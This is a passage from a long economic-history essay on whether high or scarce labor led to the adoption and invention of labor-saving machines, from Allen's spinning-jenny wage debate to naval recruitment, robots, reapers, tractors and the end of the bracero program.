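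The answer therefore depends on who did the carding. If a spinner received her cotton already carded, or her children carded it, she could spend all her time at the jenny, and the higher French return applies. *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, a follow-up paper by Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, offers a different economic explanation. Labor-saving machines paid only if sales grew enough to cover their upfront cost, and for some time only England had a large enough market. Relative prices still matter in this account, but they are not sufficient without demand.

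### What hand spinners earned

Allen's 2013 paper extended the calculation to earlier periods to explain why nobody had invented the jenny sooner. Before 1700 the jenny would have returned less than 3%. The return jumped to 20% in 1700 and reached about 33% by mid-century, because spinners' wages rose. In his wage series, which he took largely from the historian Craig Muldrew, a full-time spinner earned about 4 pence a day in the 1630s, 6 in 1700, 8 in 1750 and 12 in the early 1770s.

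Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, checked the sources of these figures and found that several came from pamphleteers promoting one branch of the wool trade or another. They compiled their own series from the accounts of cloth merchants, workhouses, spinning schools and charities, and added wages set by magistrates and the claims of contemporary observers. The series contains more than 2,500 daily wages for spinners of wool, flax, hemp and cotton between the late sixteenth and early nineteenth centuries.

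Most spinners' wages came to 3 or 4 pence a day. The average was 3.7 pence in the 1750s, 3.2 in the 1760s and 4.5 in the 1770s, when other women who worked by the day earned more than 6. Payments in account books were consistently lower than the wages that outside observers reported, which is a good reason to distrust the observers. Because merchants paid by the pound spun, Humphries and Schneider often had to calculate a daily wage from the piece rate and an estimate of how much a woman could spin. The 69 spinners in the cash book of Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth merchant, averaged 3.4 pounds a week in 1758–59, whereas historians had commonly assumed a pound a day.

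They gave several reasons why pay stayed low while the industry grew. Merchants who needed more yarn could send wool to villages farther away, where women had little other paid work. Workhouses supplied cheap labor, and yarn makers in Suffolk met once a year to agree on pay.

Allen replied that nobody knows how many hours these women worked. He said his figure of 8 pence a day was what the typical spinner would have earned if she had worked full time. He had always assumed that she worked 40% of a full day, which gives 3.2 pence, very close to what Humphries and Schneider found after 1730. He also thought Humphries and Schneider had taken their productivity figures from unrepresentative spinners, since pupils in spinning schools were still learning and parishes gave charity to women who could not support themselves. He relied instead on Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade and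 an 1899 American government survey of hand and machine work. Both seemed to show that spinning a pound of cotton took a little over a day.

The two sides continued the argument in the *Economic History Review* in 2020. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider added 1,726 observations and found much the same result. They agreed that some women spun part time but thought many worked full days whenever a merchant had fiber to give them and did other jobs in between. In the records they checked, married women, whom one would expect to spin shorter hours, produced at most 10% less than unmarried women.

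They also pointed out that Guest's figure for the number of workers who supplied one weaver implies little more than half a pound per spinner per day. They doubted that the American survey's investigators could have found anyone in 1899 who remembered spinning cotton by hand for a living. Thomas Jefferson had recorded how much the women he enslaved could spin in a day, and for cotton the average was half a pound.

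Humphries and Schneider probably have the better evidence on hours, but this makes little difference to whether a jenny was profitable in England. Allen's formula multiplies the daily wage by the fraction of the day worked. A woman who could earn 8 pence in a full day but spun for 40% of it would save the same amount with a jenny that tripled her output as a woman who spun all day for 3.2 pence. A jenny could therefore be profitable even if spinners' earnings were low.

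Their evidence on trends is more damaging to Allen's argument. If rising wages led to the invention of the jenny, the cost of hand spinning should have risen before the mid-1760s. Humphries and Schneider collected 2,187 piece rates, the amounts merchants paid per pound of yarn regardless of spinning time, and found no significant trend and no jump around 1760. Allen's own series no longer shows a rise in this period either. By 2018 he had dropped the figure of 12 pence for the early 1770s, which seems to have come from a single remark by Young, and without it his wages are flat from 1750 until 1779. Even taken at face value, his rates of return passed 15% by 1700, more than sixty years before Hargreaves built the jenny.

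This evidence is weakest for cotton, the fiber that Hargreaves's machine spun. Two of the 26 wages from the 1760s in the original sample were for cotton. The economic history blogger pseudoerasmus, in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, noted that labor markets in the countryside were probably very local. Cotton spinners in Lancashire could have become scarce and expensive while wool spinners in Essex stayed cheap. He also argued that merchants could not keep adding households to their networks forever, since each one meant another trip to deliver fiber and another to collect the yarn.

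In a comment on that essay, the textile historian John Styles said that a local shortage of cotton yarn would have mattered only for certain products. Makers of checked and striped cloth could use more linen yarn, which they imported cheaply from low-wage countries. Makers of cotton stockings and of Blackburn greys, a cloth for printing that Hargreaves wove, could not do so as easily. Styles found the hypothesis harder to apply to Lewis Paul, who put large sums into a cotton-spinning machine with his backers in the 1730s, when the British cotton industry was still small. Paul may simply have hoped for high profits on what was then a luxury product.

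### What London builders earned

Much of Allen's broader case for high British wages relies on evidence from the building trades, because hospitals, churches and other institutions kept records of what they paid for a day's work. The historian Judy Stephenson found that in London these payments went to contractors, who kept part of the money before paying their men. According to pseudoerasmus's account of her results, workers received at least 20–30% less than historians had thought.

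Allen objected that she had inferred this from the books of a single contractor. The better-paid craftsmen in those books earned exactly what his series gives. Averaging in the others, who earned 15% less, lowers the figure for craftsmen by about 8%, and he put the correction for laborers at 17%. He added that most builders worked for piece rates and probably earned more than their official daily wage.

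Even a larger correction would narrow the gap with France without closing it. According to pseudoerasmus, Stephenson's adjustment raises real wages in Paris from about 50% of the London level to 62% in the third quarter of the eighteenth century, and from 57% to 71% in the years just after. Her finding also matters more for living standards than for the incentive to adopt machines. A hospital that hired builders through a contractor also paid his margin, so its labor cost as much as Allen thought. The contractor paid the lower wage and would have compared the cost of a machine with that wage.

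French wages are also in dispute. The economist Vincent Geloso pointed out that Allen's wage series for Strasbourg is low for much of the eighteenth century compared with those in nearby towns. Allen accepted the point but said that correcting it would not change his ratio of wages to capital costs much, because builders' wages are also part of the cost of a workshop or machine.

### Wages and output per worker

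The economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda accept that wages were higher in Britain than in France but doubt that labor was more expensive. In *Precocious Albion* (2014) they argued that British workers were better fed and better trained, and so got more done. Employers want to save on unit labor cost. By Young's figures, English spinners earned 39% more than French ones. If they also spun 39% more yarn in a day, a pound of yarn cost the same to spin in both countries, and high wages gave an English merchant no extra reason to want a machine.

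Some of Allen's own evidence supports his critics. To show that British families lived well, he cited estimates that British men averaged about 172 centimeters in height in the late eighteenth century, compared with under 164 for French soldiers. He concluded that British adults were strong and skilled. Such workers should produce more per day, which would make them less expensive than their wages suggest. According to pseudoerasmus, Allen raised the question of unit labor cost in his 2009 book on the Industrial Revolution but mostly assumed that it was higher in England.

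The best test would be to compare British and French piece rates for yarn of the same fineness, since a piece rate for hand spinning is already a unit labor cost. Nobody has yet done a study of French spinners' pay like the one Humphries and Schneider did for Britain. They called for research on what spinners on the continent actually received, noting that Allen's French wages depend heavily on the same kind of observer whose British figures turned out to be too high.

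Better data exist for a later period, around 1910, when cotton mills in rich and poor countries used similar machinery, much of it English-made. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), the economic historian Gregory Clark compared how many workers each country employed to tend these machines. One New England worker did as much as 1.5 in Britain, 2.3 in Germany and nearly 6 in India, China, Japan or Greece.

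These differences offset much of the gap in wages. A British mill worker earned about $5.00 a week, a German $3.80 and an Indian $0.78. A German mill paid about a quarter less per worker than a British one but needed about 50% more workers, so it spent roughly 17% more on labor for the same output. Indian wages were 84% below British ones, yet an Indian mill spent only about 40% less on labor for the same output. Comparing wages alone would therefore greatly overstate India's labor-cost advantage over Lancashire and give Germany an advantage it didn't have.

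Clark had to rule out that Indian mills used more workers per machine because workers were cheap. In that case, low output per worker would be a sensible response to low wages and not a hidden cost. He calculated that the extra workers added too little output to explain the gap. He also rejected training and management as explanations, and attributed the rest of the gap to local culture, meaning how hard workers in each place were willing to work. This is the least convincing part of his argument, since he reached it by eliminating the alternatives. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms free advice from management consultants, and productivity rose 17% in the first year. Management therefore probably explained part of the difference in Clark's mills too.

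Clark's comparison shows that output per worker can differ between countries by more than the wage gap on which Allen's argument depends, though it does not measure how productive French spinners were in 1780. It also shows that by 1910 mills in India and Japan were using modern spinning machinery while paying some of the lowest wages in the world. Allen would expect this, because more than a century of improvements had lowered the machines' break-even wage so far that cheap labor no longer prevented their adoption.

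### Mechanical skill and the current state of the dispute

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda followed up their objection in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) by examining which English counties developed large textile industries between the 1760s and the 1830s. Those counties had started with low wages and many workers with mechanical skills, especially in metalworking. Literacy and the number of banks explained little of the difference between counties. Wages then rose sharply in the industrial north and collapsed in the previously richer south.

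English counties with lower wages tended to have more machines. Humphries and Schneider had similarly described textile production moving north in search of cheaper labor. Allen can fairly answer that his hypothesis compares countries, and that a low wage in Lancashire could still have been high by French or Indian standards. A machine that is profitable at Lancashire wages would also be profitable at London's higher wages, but a manufacturer who can choose where to put it has good reason to choose Lancashire. The county evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that an area needed expensive labor to industrialize than against the claim that high British wages made machines profitable.

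Mechanical skill could also explain why jennies were cheaper in England than in France. A French jenny cost two-thirds more than an English one at the exchange rate, and this did more than the lower French wage to make it unprofitable. A good supply of clockmakers, smiths and toolmakers in England would have made machines cheaper to build and repair. Under Allen's approach, this is a low price of capital, while Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda would count it as skill, so the two explanations overlap here more than the debate suggests.

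Evidence from outside England is mixed. Pseudoerasmus noted that Italians had mechanized silk throwing, the equivalent of spinning for silk, before 1700 and without wages as high as Britain's. Scotland industrialized at almost the same time as England although its wages were lower. But he also cited a study of Catalonia by Julio Martínez-Galarraga and Marc Prat, who found that relatively high wages helped bring about industrialization there.

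More recently, Meredith Paker, Judy Stephenson and Patrick Wallis have argued that employers in early modern England had considerable control over the wages they paid. If yarn merchants did too, low wages are less of a problem for Allen than they seem. A merchant who employs 400 spinners at 3 pence a day and has to offer 3¼ pence to attract another 40 must usually pay the higher rate to all of them. The new spinners cost 130 pence a day and the raise for the others costs another 100, so each new spinner adds 5¾ pence to his daily wage bill. He could therefore have a good reason to want a machine even though all the wages he paid were low.

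Historians now have much better evidence on British spinners than Allen had in 2007, and it counts against his explanation of when the jenny appeared. His explanation of why English spinners bought the jenny and French spinners did not has held up better, but it depends on how much a French jenny cost, who did the carding, and whether French yarn cost less per pound to spin than English yarn. The last question matters most for the claim about cheap labor, and French account books may still contain the answer.

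## Whether scarce labor leads to invention as well as adoption

The records of British spinners give little evidence that rising wages led Hargreaves to build the jenny, but one machine is not enough to show whether expensive labor leads to invention in general. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind," the kind that saves whatever has become more expensive. Economists call this induced innovation. If Hicks was right, people in a world where labor was cheap everywhere would invent fewer labor-saving machines as well as use fewer.

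### Salter's objection

The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, so a dollar saved on machinery is worth as much to it as a dollar saved on wages. In his view, higher wages make any saving welcome but give the firm no particular reason to look for labor-saving methods unless those are easier to find.

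Whether this is right depends on what the firm can already buy. Suppose it spends $60 on labor and $40 on capital per unit, and can pay for one of two research projects that cost the same. One would cut its use of labor by 10% and the other its use of capital by 15%, so either would save $6 per unit. If wages rise by half, the labor bill rises to $90. The labor-saving project would then save $9, while the other would still save $6, as Hicks would predict.

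But suppose the firm can also buy an existing machine that cuts its use of labor by a third and raises its capital costs to $65 a unit. At the old wage, the machine would have raised the total cost of a unit from $100 to $105, so the firm didn't buy it. At the new wage, it lowers the cost from $130 to $125, so the firm buys it. The labor bill then falls back to $60, which makes the labor-saving project worth only $6, while the capital-saving one is worth $9.75. The weak form of the cheap-labor claim can therefore be true where the strong form is false, because higher wages have led the firm to adopt a machine but have given it more reason to research saving capital than saving labor.

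Salter also explained how high wages can modernize an industry without any new inventions. As *The systemic downside of flexible labour market regimes* summarizes his argument, firms keep old equipment as long as it covers its running costs, much as Jerome's mill executives kept their old looms. Wages are often most of those costs, so when wages rise, firms scrap their oldest machines sooner and replace them with better ones already on sale.

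### Habakkuk on American labor

In *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk used labor scarcity to explain why American manufacturers mechanized faster than British ones. He argued that cheap, fertile land let Americans earn a good living by farming, so factory owners had to pay well to attract them. Labor was also "inelastic," meaning that employers could not easily find more workers.

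Unskilled workers were especially scarce in America, so their pay was closer to skilled workers' pay than in Britain. This made mechanization more profitable, as in Jerome's example of a machine that costs $100 a day. Habakkuk thought American manufacturers searched harder for labor-saving methods and were more willing to scrap old equipment. He accepted that most of the resulting inventions were modifications of existing machines.

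Critics replied that capital was expensive in America too. Suppose a machine costs $500 and loses 5% of its value each year. At 5% interest it costs $50 a year to own, and at 10% it costs $75. If British manufacturers borrowed at 5% and American manufacturers at 10%, the Americans would have a stronger reason to buy the machine only if American wages were more than 50% above British wages. Peter Temin argued in the 1960s that high American interest rates should have led American manufacturers to use less capital per worker than the British did.

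American manufacturers had other reasons to use machines. Timber was cheap, so they could use fast woodworking machines that wasted too much wood to be economical in Britain. In 1946 the economist Erwin Rothbarth attributed the efficiency of American industry to its larger market. Cheap land helps explain the cheap timber, the prosperous farmers who bought factory goods, and the high wages, so comparing the United States with Britain cannot show how much labor scarcity mattered on its own.

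### When scarcity encourages new technology

In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Acemoglu worked out the conditions under which scarce labor would lead to better technology, which neither Hicks nor Habakkuk had done. He found that the effect depends on how technology changes the marginal product of labor, the amount that one additional worker adds to output.

Let G(L, θ) be the output of L workers with technology θ, where a higher θ means better technology that costs more to develop. Scarce labor encourages technological advance if

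∂²G / ∂L∂θ < 0

which means that better technology lowers the marginal product of labor. Acemoglu calls such technology strongly labor saving. If the expression is positive, better technology makes an additional worker more valuable, and scarce labor discourages it. He calls this kind strongly labor complementary.

The table gives a hypothetical example of each kind on a farm, with output in sacks of grain.

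| | Output with 10 workers | Output with 9 workers | Added by the tenth worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Machine that replaces workers | 120 | 117 | 3 |
| Tool that raises each worker's output by 20% | 120 | 110.4 | 9.6 |

With ten workers, the machine and the tool each add 20 sacks. If one worker leaves, the machine adds 25 sacks and the tool only 18.4. A farmer would therefore want a machine priced at the equivalent of 22 sacks only after losing the worker, and a tool priced at 19 sacks only while he still had all ten.

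The threshing machine, which beats grain loose from the stalk, is probably an example of the first kind. It took over much of the winter work on English farms and left an additional laborer with less to do. The turnip cutter is closer to the second kind, because farms used it to prepare animal feed they had not prepared before, and someone had to operate it.

The spinning jenny is harder to classify. If it tripled a spinner's hourly output, an additional spinner became more valuable unless the price of yarn fell by more than two-thirds. A machine can reduce the labor in each pound of yarn without being strongly labor saving in Acemoglu's sense. He thought that the technologies of the British and American industrial revolutions may well have met his condition, but that those of today's industrialized economies may not. He took the long rise in wages as a sign that technology has usually made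 workers more valuable, although the newest machines could still make them less valuable.

His result also requires that what is profitable for a single firm differ from what is best for the economy. If every firm already uses the best technology for its circumstances, a method that suits Americans because labor is scarce would reduce net output in Britain, since British firms would otherwise already be using it. Adopting it is a sensible response to American wages but not a technological advance. Scarcity can bring about an advance if firms learn from each other's choices, or if a company that sells technology develops too little of it because it cannot collect the full benefit.

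### Men taken by the navy

To test whether a shortage of workers leads farms or firms to use machines, economists need places where workers became scarce for reasons unrelated to the local economy. In *Fighting for Growth*, Voth, Caprettini and Trew (2026) found such places in England during the wars against France from 1793 to 1815, when more than 10% of British men served in the armed forces. Recruitment was much heavier in some places than in others, and few workers moved to fill the gaps, partly because they could lose their right to poor relief if they left their home parish.

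Caprettini's *Where have all the workers gone?* quotes a writer in Yorkshire who reported in 1800 that wages had risen by 20 to 25% and blamed the army and navy. According to an official survey of Dorset in 1812, farmers were buying threshing machines mainly because laborers were scarce, especially near the sea.

An earlier version of *Fighting for Growth* (2022) measured adoption using government surveys of farming and newspaper advertisements for farms, which often listed the machines included. The researchers counted 3,878 labor-saving machines, such as threshing machines and horse-drawn rakes, and 997 machines that did work farms had not previously done, such as turnip cutters. They then divided England and Wales into about 2,600 areas of equal size and compared the number of machines in each with the number of recruits per head.

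Areas that lost more men to recruitment had more labor-saving machines, but this alone does not show that recruitment caused adoption. Threshing machines could have put men out of work and driven them to enlist. The researchers therefore used the depth of the sea, which affected recruitment but had no obvious connection with farming.

Each navy captain had to find his own crew. He would anchor offshore and send a press gang in small boats to the nearest beach to force men to serve. The largest warships needed about 15 meters of water to anchor safely, so places far from deep water lost fewer men. The researchers compared only areas within 15 kilometers of the coast and adjusted for each area's exact distance from the coast. Distance to deep water predicted naval recruitment but not army recruitment or the location of commercial ports.

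Two neighboring districts of Norfolk illustrate the method. Smithdon was 2.4 kilometers from deep water and Clackclose was 39. They had similar populations, and about two-fifths of workers in each were in farming. The navy recruited in Smithdon but not in Clackclose, and the newspapers and surveys record 14 labor-saving machines in Smithdon and seven in Clackclose.

Across the whole coastal sample, doubling naval recruitment led to about one extra labor-saving machine per area, compared with an average of 1.4. It had no clear effect on turnip cutters and similar machines. A general boom in farming, by contrast, would probably have increased the use of both kinds. The difference also fits Acemoglu's theory that scarce labor encourages only technology that makes an additional worker less valuable.

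The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than 0.1 extra machines to about 2.1. The estimate is nearly 20 times as large as the one from a simple comparison of areas across the country. Voth and colleagues attribute most of the difference to poor records, since they had crew lists for only about a third of ships, and only 30% of the entries gave a precise place of origin. Such errors make a real relationship look weaker, so the explanation is plausible. The navy could also have affected farms in other ways. If it bought more grain near its anchorages, for example, threshing machines would have become more profitable there even without a shortage of workers.

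Labor scarcity had a much larger effect where mechanical skill was available. The researchers used apprenticeship records from 1710 to 1791 to find places that had trained wheelwrights, watchmakers and other mechanics. In the simple comparison, doubling total recruitment was associated with about 0.3 more labor-saving machines in areas with at least two such apprentices, but only about 0.02 more, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in areas with none. The effect was also stronger in areas with banks. Farmers who had lost laborers still needed someone to repair the machines and a way to pay for them.

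This is good evidence for the weak form of the cheap-labor claim. It is weaker evidence about invention, because the Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle had built his threshing machine before the wars began. But the earlier version of the study also examined 306 steam-powered threshing machines that makers entered in agricultural competitions between 1841 and 1872. An entry was about 2 to 3% more productive for every ten additional threshing machines that had been in use within 50 kilometers during the earlier period. Makers may have learned from machines that farmers had bought because of the war. If so, adoption led to improvement, and scarce labor affected invention indirectly and decades later. The summary of the 2026 version makes no claim about this and is more cautious in general. It states only that the results suggest a causal link and that the effect of scarcity "appears to be larger"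 where mechanics were abundant.

### Cholera in France

Cholera reduced the French workforce in 1832, 1849 and 1854, before doctors understood how the disease spread. The economist Raphaël Franck compared parts of the country with different death rates, using summer temperatures to isolate differences in mortality unrelated to the local economy. Where more people died, farms adopted more new technology in the short run, but industry adopted less.

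Voth and colleagues call these effects ambiguous, but Acemoglu's theory allows for them. If farm machines mostly replaced laborers while industrial machines made them more productive, a shortage of workers would encourage farm machines and discourage industrial ones. This has not been shown, because nobody has measured how each French machine changed the marginal product of labor.

An epidemic reduces the supply of labor, but it also kills customers and disrupts trade. That may have harmed factories more than farms, because people can put off buying cloth or tools more easily than food. Naval recruitment is a better test of scarce labor. It took British workers from their parishes, but the navy still had to feed and clothe them, so demand fell less.

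### Immigration and wage floors in modern factories

In American factories, an increase in the supply of low-paid workers had the opposite effect to wartime recruitment. In a 2011 study, the economist Ethan Lewis compared metropolitan areas during the 1980s and 1990s, when many immigrants with little schooling arrived. Immigrants tend to settle near people from the same country, so he could use earlier settlement patterns, rather than where factories were hiring, to predict where they would go.

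Lewis found that factories in areas with more low-skilled immigration adopted less automation machinery per unit of output than factories elsewhere, even though their initial adoption plans were similar. This is evidence that cheap labor can slow adoption even in a rich country with good access to credit, electricity and technicians, but the study covers only the metalworking and equipment industries.

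Higher labor costs encouraged automation in China. Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang used customs records to identify which Chinese manufacturers imported industrial robots between 2008 and 2012. Local governments raised minimum wages by different amounts and at different times, and firms that faced larger increases became more likely to buy robots. Acemoglu's theory predicts this for labor-saving machines because, under its standard assumptions, a minimum wage above the market level has the same effect as a shortage of workers.

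Few Chinese firms bought robots in those years, so the minimum wage can explain only a small part of the later growth in robot use. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese wages had risen a lot by then but were still well below German or American wages. Government support for robots and the size of China's manufacturing sector also help explain China's share.

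### Aging and the invention of robots

Aging also makes some kinds of workers scarce, and it affects invention as well as adoption. In their 2022 article *Demographics and Automation*, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reasoned that industrial robots mainly do the work of middle-aged production workers, who become scarcer relative to older workers as a population ages. They found that differences in aging accounted for about 35% of the variation in robot adoption across some 60 countries. Aging countries also exported more robots and filed more robot patents.

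Aging is a good test because it depends largely on births decades before a factory decides whether to buy robots. But countries are less comparable than neighboring English parishes. Germany, Japan and South Korea have aged quickly and also have large car or electronics industries, which are the main users of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted for differences in industry and found a similar pattern among American local labor markets, which makes it less likely that a few industrial countries explain the result.

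Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that countries and regions with lower birth rates had more labor-saving patents and more high-tech activity. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* reports that, over seven decades, falling birth rates also went with higher wages and output per worker. Acemoglu and colleagues found that education and women's employment, both of which may rise when women have fewer children, did not explain the pattern. Neither did the decline of farming or the increase in capital per worker when there are fewer workers.

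They also used differences in deaths during the Second World War to separate the effect of a shortage of young people from that of a smaller population overall, and found that the shortage mattered. Countries with heavy war deaths had often also been bombed and occupied and had to rebuild much of their industry, so the effect of the shortage is harder to isolate here than in the evidence based on the depth of the English sea. Even so, because it includes patents, the study is the broadest evidence for the strong form of the claim. It is harder to apply to AI, and according to MIT's summary of the research, technology may respond differently than it did in past decades.

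A few historical studies also connect scarce labor with invention. David Andersson, Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz found that Swedish districts that lost more people to emigration later produced more patents. Shmuel San found more labor-saving innovation for American crops whose growers lost Mexican farmworkers.

However, inventors sometimes make a more available input easier to use instead of economizing on the scarce one. The American Civil War cut off most of Britain's American cotton, and the economic historian Walker Hanlon found that British inventors responded with more machines suited to other cotton, mainly from India. Inventors in a country with plentiful unskilled labor might similarly develop tools that make those workers more productive. Cheap labor would then change the direction of invention without necessarily reducing the amount.

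### Whether a whole low-wage economy falls behind

Most of these studies compare places within one country after a change in the supply of workers. They are good at showing whether farms or factories with fewer workers use more machines than others, but adding up their results does not necessarily give the effect on the whole country. If a village carpenter could build only ten threshing machines a year, farmers who had lost their laborers might have bought machines that would otherwise have gone to their neighbors. The comparison would show a difference between the two groups even if the total number of machines stayed the same.

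Local comparisons also reveal little about invention, because neighboring districts can buy the same machines. Farmers in Smithdon and Clackclose could buy the same threshing machine, so a difference between the two districts cannot show whether Britain would have had fewer inventions without the war. Comparisons between older and younger countries have the same problem, because firms in a young country with low wages can buy robots from Japan or Germany, as Chinese manufacturers did.

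Imports do not remove the disadvantage entirely. A robot maker whose customers pay workers $40,000 a year can sell them a machine that breaks even when it replaces a worker paid $25,000, and may have little reason to develop one that breaks even at a wage of $3,000. Low-wage countries would then have to wait for the price to fall, as Allen thought France and India had to wait for better spinning machines. How long they wait depends on whether makers can also profit from selling to employers who pay less, and on whether those employers can find people to install and repair the machines. A maker might find it profitable to sell in a country with 100 million low-paid workers but not in one with a million.

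## Farm machinery when workers became scarce

American farmers often waited years to adopt labor-saving machines, although they paid some of the highest wages in the world. Obed Hussey patented a reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain, in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick patented a rival in 1834. Few farmers bought either machine until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation for the timing, according to the Richmond Fed, is that the Crimean War cut off Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In the 1960s the economist Paul David argued instead that most farms had been too small for a reaper to be profitable.

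### The reaper and the size of the farm

A reaper costs about as much to own whether it cuts 10 acres a year or 50. Suppose owning it costs cK a year, it saves l days of harvest work per acre, and a day's work costs w. On a farm with S acres of grain, it pays when

wlS > cK, or equivalently S > cK / (wl)

This is the break-even condition with running costs left out and lS in place of L. The right-hand side is the threshold, the acreage above which the reaper lowers costs. If a reaper costs $18 a year to own and saves half a day's work per acre, the threshold is 36 acres at a harvest wage of $1 a day. At $1.20 it falls to 30 acres, so the reaper would now lower costs for a farmer with 32 acres, which it would not have done at $1.

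David argued that in the 1850s farms were getting larger while the threshold was falling. Grain production was moving from the East to the flat, fertile land of the Midwest. Demand for workers was also rising there, so labor became more expensive compared with reapers.

The economic historian Alan Olmstead objected that farmers did not each have to own a reaper. Two neighbors with 20 acres each could share one and pass the 36-acre threshold together, or a farmer could pay an owner to cut his grain. Olmstead had also recalculated David's threshold, and Lewis Jones found a mistake in the result. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979), Olmstead conceded the mistake but called the recalculation the least important of his three points.

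Later evidence supports Olmstead on sharing. *Beyond the Threshold* (1995) uses new data on early buyers to show that a surprisingly large number had small farms. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping helped the machine spread quickly.

Sharing had limits, because neighbors' grain ripens at about the same time. Still, sharing weakens David's explanation for the long delay more than it weakens his point about wages. A farmer who could hire a reaper by the acre did not need a large farm to use one, but he still had to compare the fee with the wages the reaper would save.

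### Why tractors took fifty years

American farmers used horses alongside tractors for about half a century. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* found that a model without barriers such as a lack of credit or information could account for the speed at which tractors spread between 1910 and 1960. Adoption was slow partly because tractors kept improving, but mainly because farming with horses, which took more labor, became relatively unprofitable only when wages rose. The working-paper version also lists the price of horses and mules among the driving forces.

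A hypothetical tractor costs $200 more a year than the horses it replaces and saves 100 days of work, so it breaks even at a wage of $2 a day. If a better model saves 125 days at the same cost, the break-even wage falls to $1.60. A farmer who pays $1.50 should keep his horses with either model available, and one who pays $1.75 should wait for the better model.

In *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, Gross gives more weight to what tractors could do. Early models spread quickly in the few kinds of farm work they suited, but other farmers had to wait for more versatile ones. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Paul Rhode also attribute the long period of mixed use largely to the technical limits of early tractors. They found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that tractors also made farms larger. A threshold calculation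 that treats farm size as fixed misses this second effect.

The explanations overlap, since a tractor that can do more jobs is also a better tractor in Manuelli and Seshadri's sense. Wages, tractor quality and farm size all rose over the same decades, so even a model that fits the national trend cannot prove that wages were the main cause. Places that suddenly lost workers provide a better test, as with naval recruitment in England.

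### The Mississippi flood of 1927

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters in the region depended on low-paid Black workers, many of them sharecroppers, and used favors and force to keep them. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, which local planters came to control. Black refugees had to work on levees and farms, and guards beat some of those who tried to leave. Many families moved north soon afterward.

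Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, studied 163 cotton-growing counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. They compared counties flooded in 1927 with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. From 1920 to 1930, the Black share of the population fell by about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and the decline lasted for decades.

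Planters in the flooded counties then bought more equipment. By 1940 the value of farm machinery there was about 46% higher than if it had followed the trend in the other counties, after adjusting for terrain, crop suitability and distance from the river. By 1970 it was more than twice as high. Tractors explain little of the early increase, because flooded counties had gained only about one extra tractor for every 25 farms by 1940.

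Some of this spending could have replaced machinery that the flood destroyed, but then the gap should have opened at once and later closed. Instead, equipment had only recovered by 1930, and the gap kept widening afterward. Hornbeck and Naidu also looked at unflooded counties near other large Southern rivers and found no similar change. The estimates for later decades are less certain because other differences between the counties had more time to matter.

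Hornbeck and Naidu found that land values did not rise substantially right after planters lost their workers. If planters had been overlooking machines that would have made them richer all along, the loss should have raised the value of their land. The finding fits the price brake: planters had been better off with cheap labor, and machines were a sensible response to losing it. But the flood also disrupted a system that had kept workers from leaving, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of higher labor costs from that of weaker control over workers.

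### Immigration quotas in the 1920s

About 800,000 people a year entered the United States from Europe in the early 1910s. Congress set a yearly limit of 360,000 in 1921 and tightened it in 1924, and by 1929 the limit was 150,000. The rules mainly kept out people from southern and eastern Europe. *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets* (Abramitzky, Ager and colleagues, 2021) compares 460 local labor markets that the rules affected to different degrees. Like Ethan Lewis's study of factories, it uses earlier settlement patterns to estimate where newcomers would have gone. A place whose immigrants were mostly Italian therefore lost more future workers than one whose immigrants were mostly German.

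Farmers in the more affected areas invested in more machinery and other capital and shifted away from crops that needed a lot of labor. City employers instead found other workers, including Americans from elsewhere in the country and immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover. Mining companies depended heavily on immigrants and could not replace them with other workers, and they had no adequate machinery to do the work until the 1940s. Mining therefore shrank in the affected areas, with less equipment as well as fewer workers.

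The quotas are less useful for testing whether scarce labor leads to invention, because they kept out scientists and inventors as well as laborers. Abramitzky and colleagues cite studies finding that the quotas reduced scientific discovery and patenting.

### The end of the bracero program

The bracero program let American employers hire Mexican workers on temporary contracts from 1942 to 1964. By its later years it supplied almost half a million seasonal farmworkers a year. In 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, which made them less attractive to hire, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. Both administrations expected American farmworkers to benefit.

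*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states by how much they relied on Mexican workers in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of hired seasonal farm labor. Those states lost roughly a third of their seasonal workers when the bracero program ended, while others had no braceros to lose.

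For a state where braceros were 30% of seasonal workers, Clemens and colleagues' model implies that wages would have risen by about 12% if farmers could not change their equipment, methods or output, and by about 3% if they could change only the amount of equipment they used. The researchers found no increase, and their estimates were precise enough to reject both predictions. The number of Americans in seasonal farm jobs did not rise in the affected states either. There is also little sign that unauthorized workers hid a shortage by taking the braceros' places. Over 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years.

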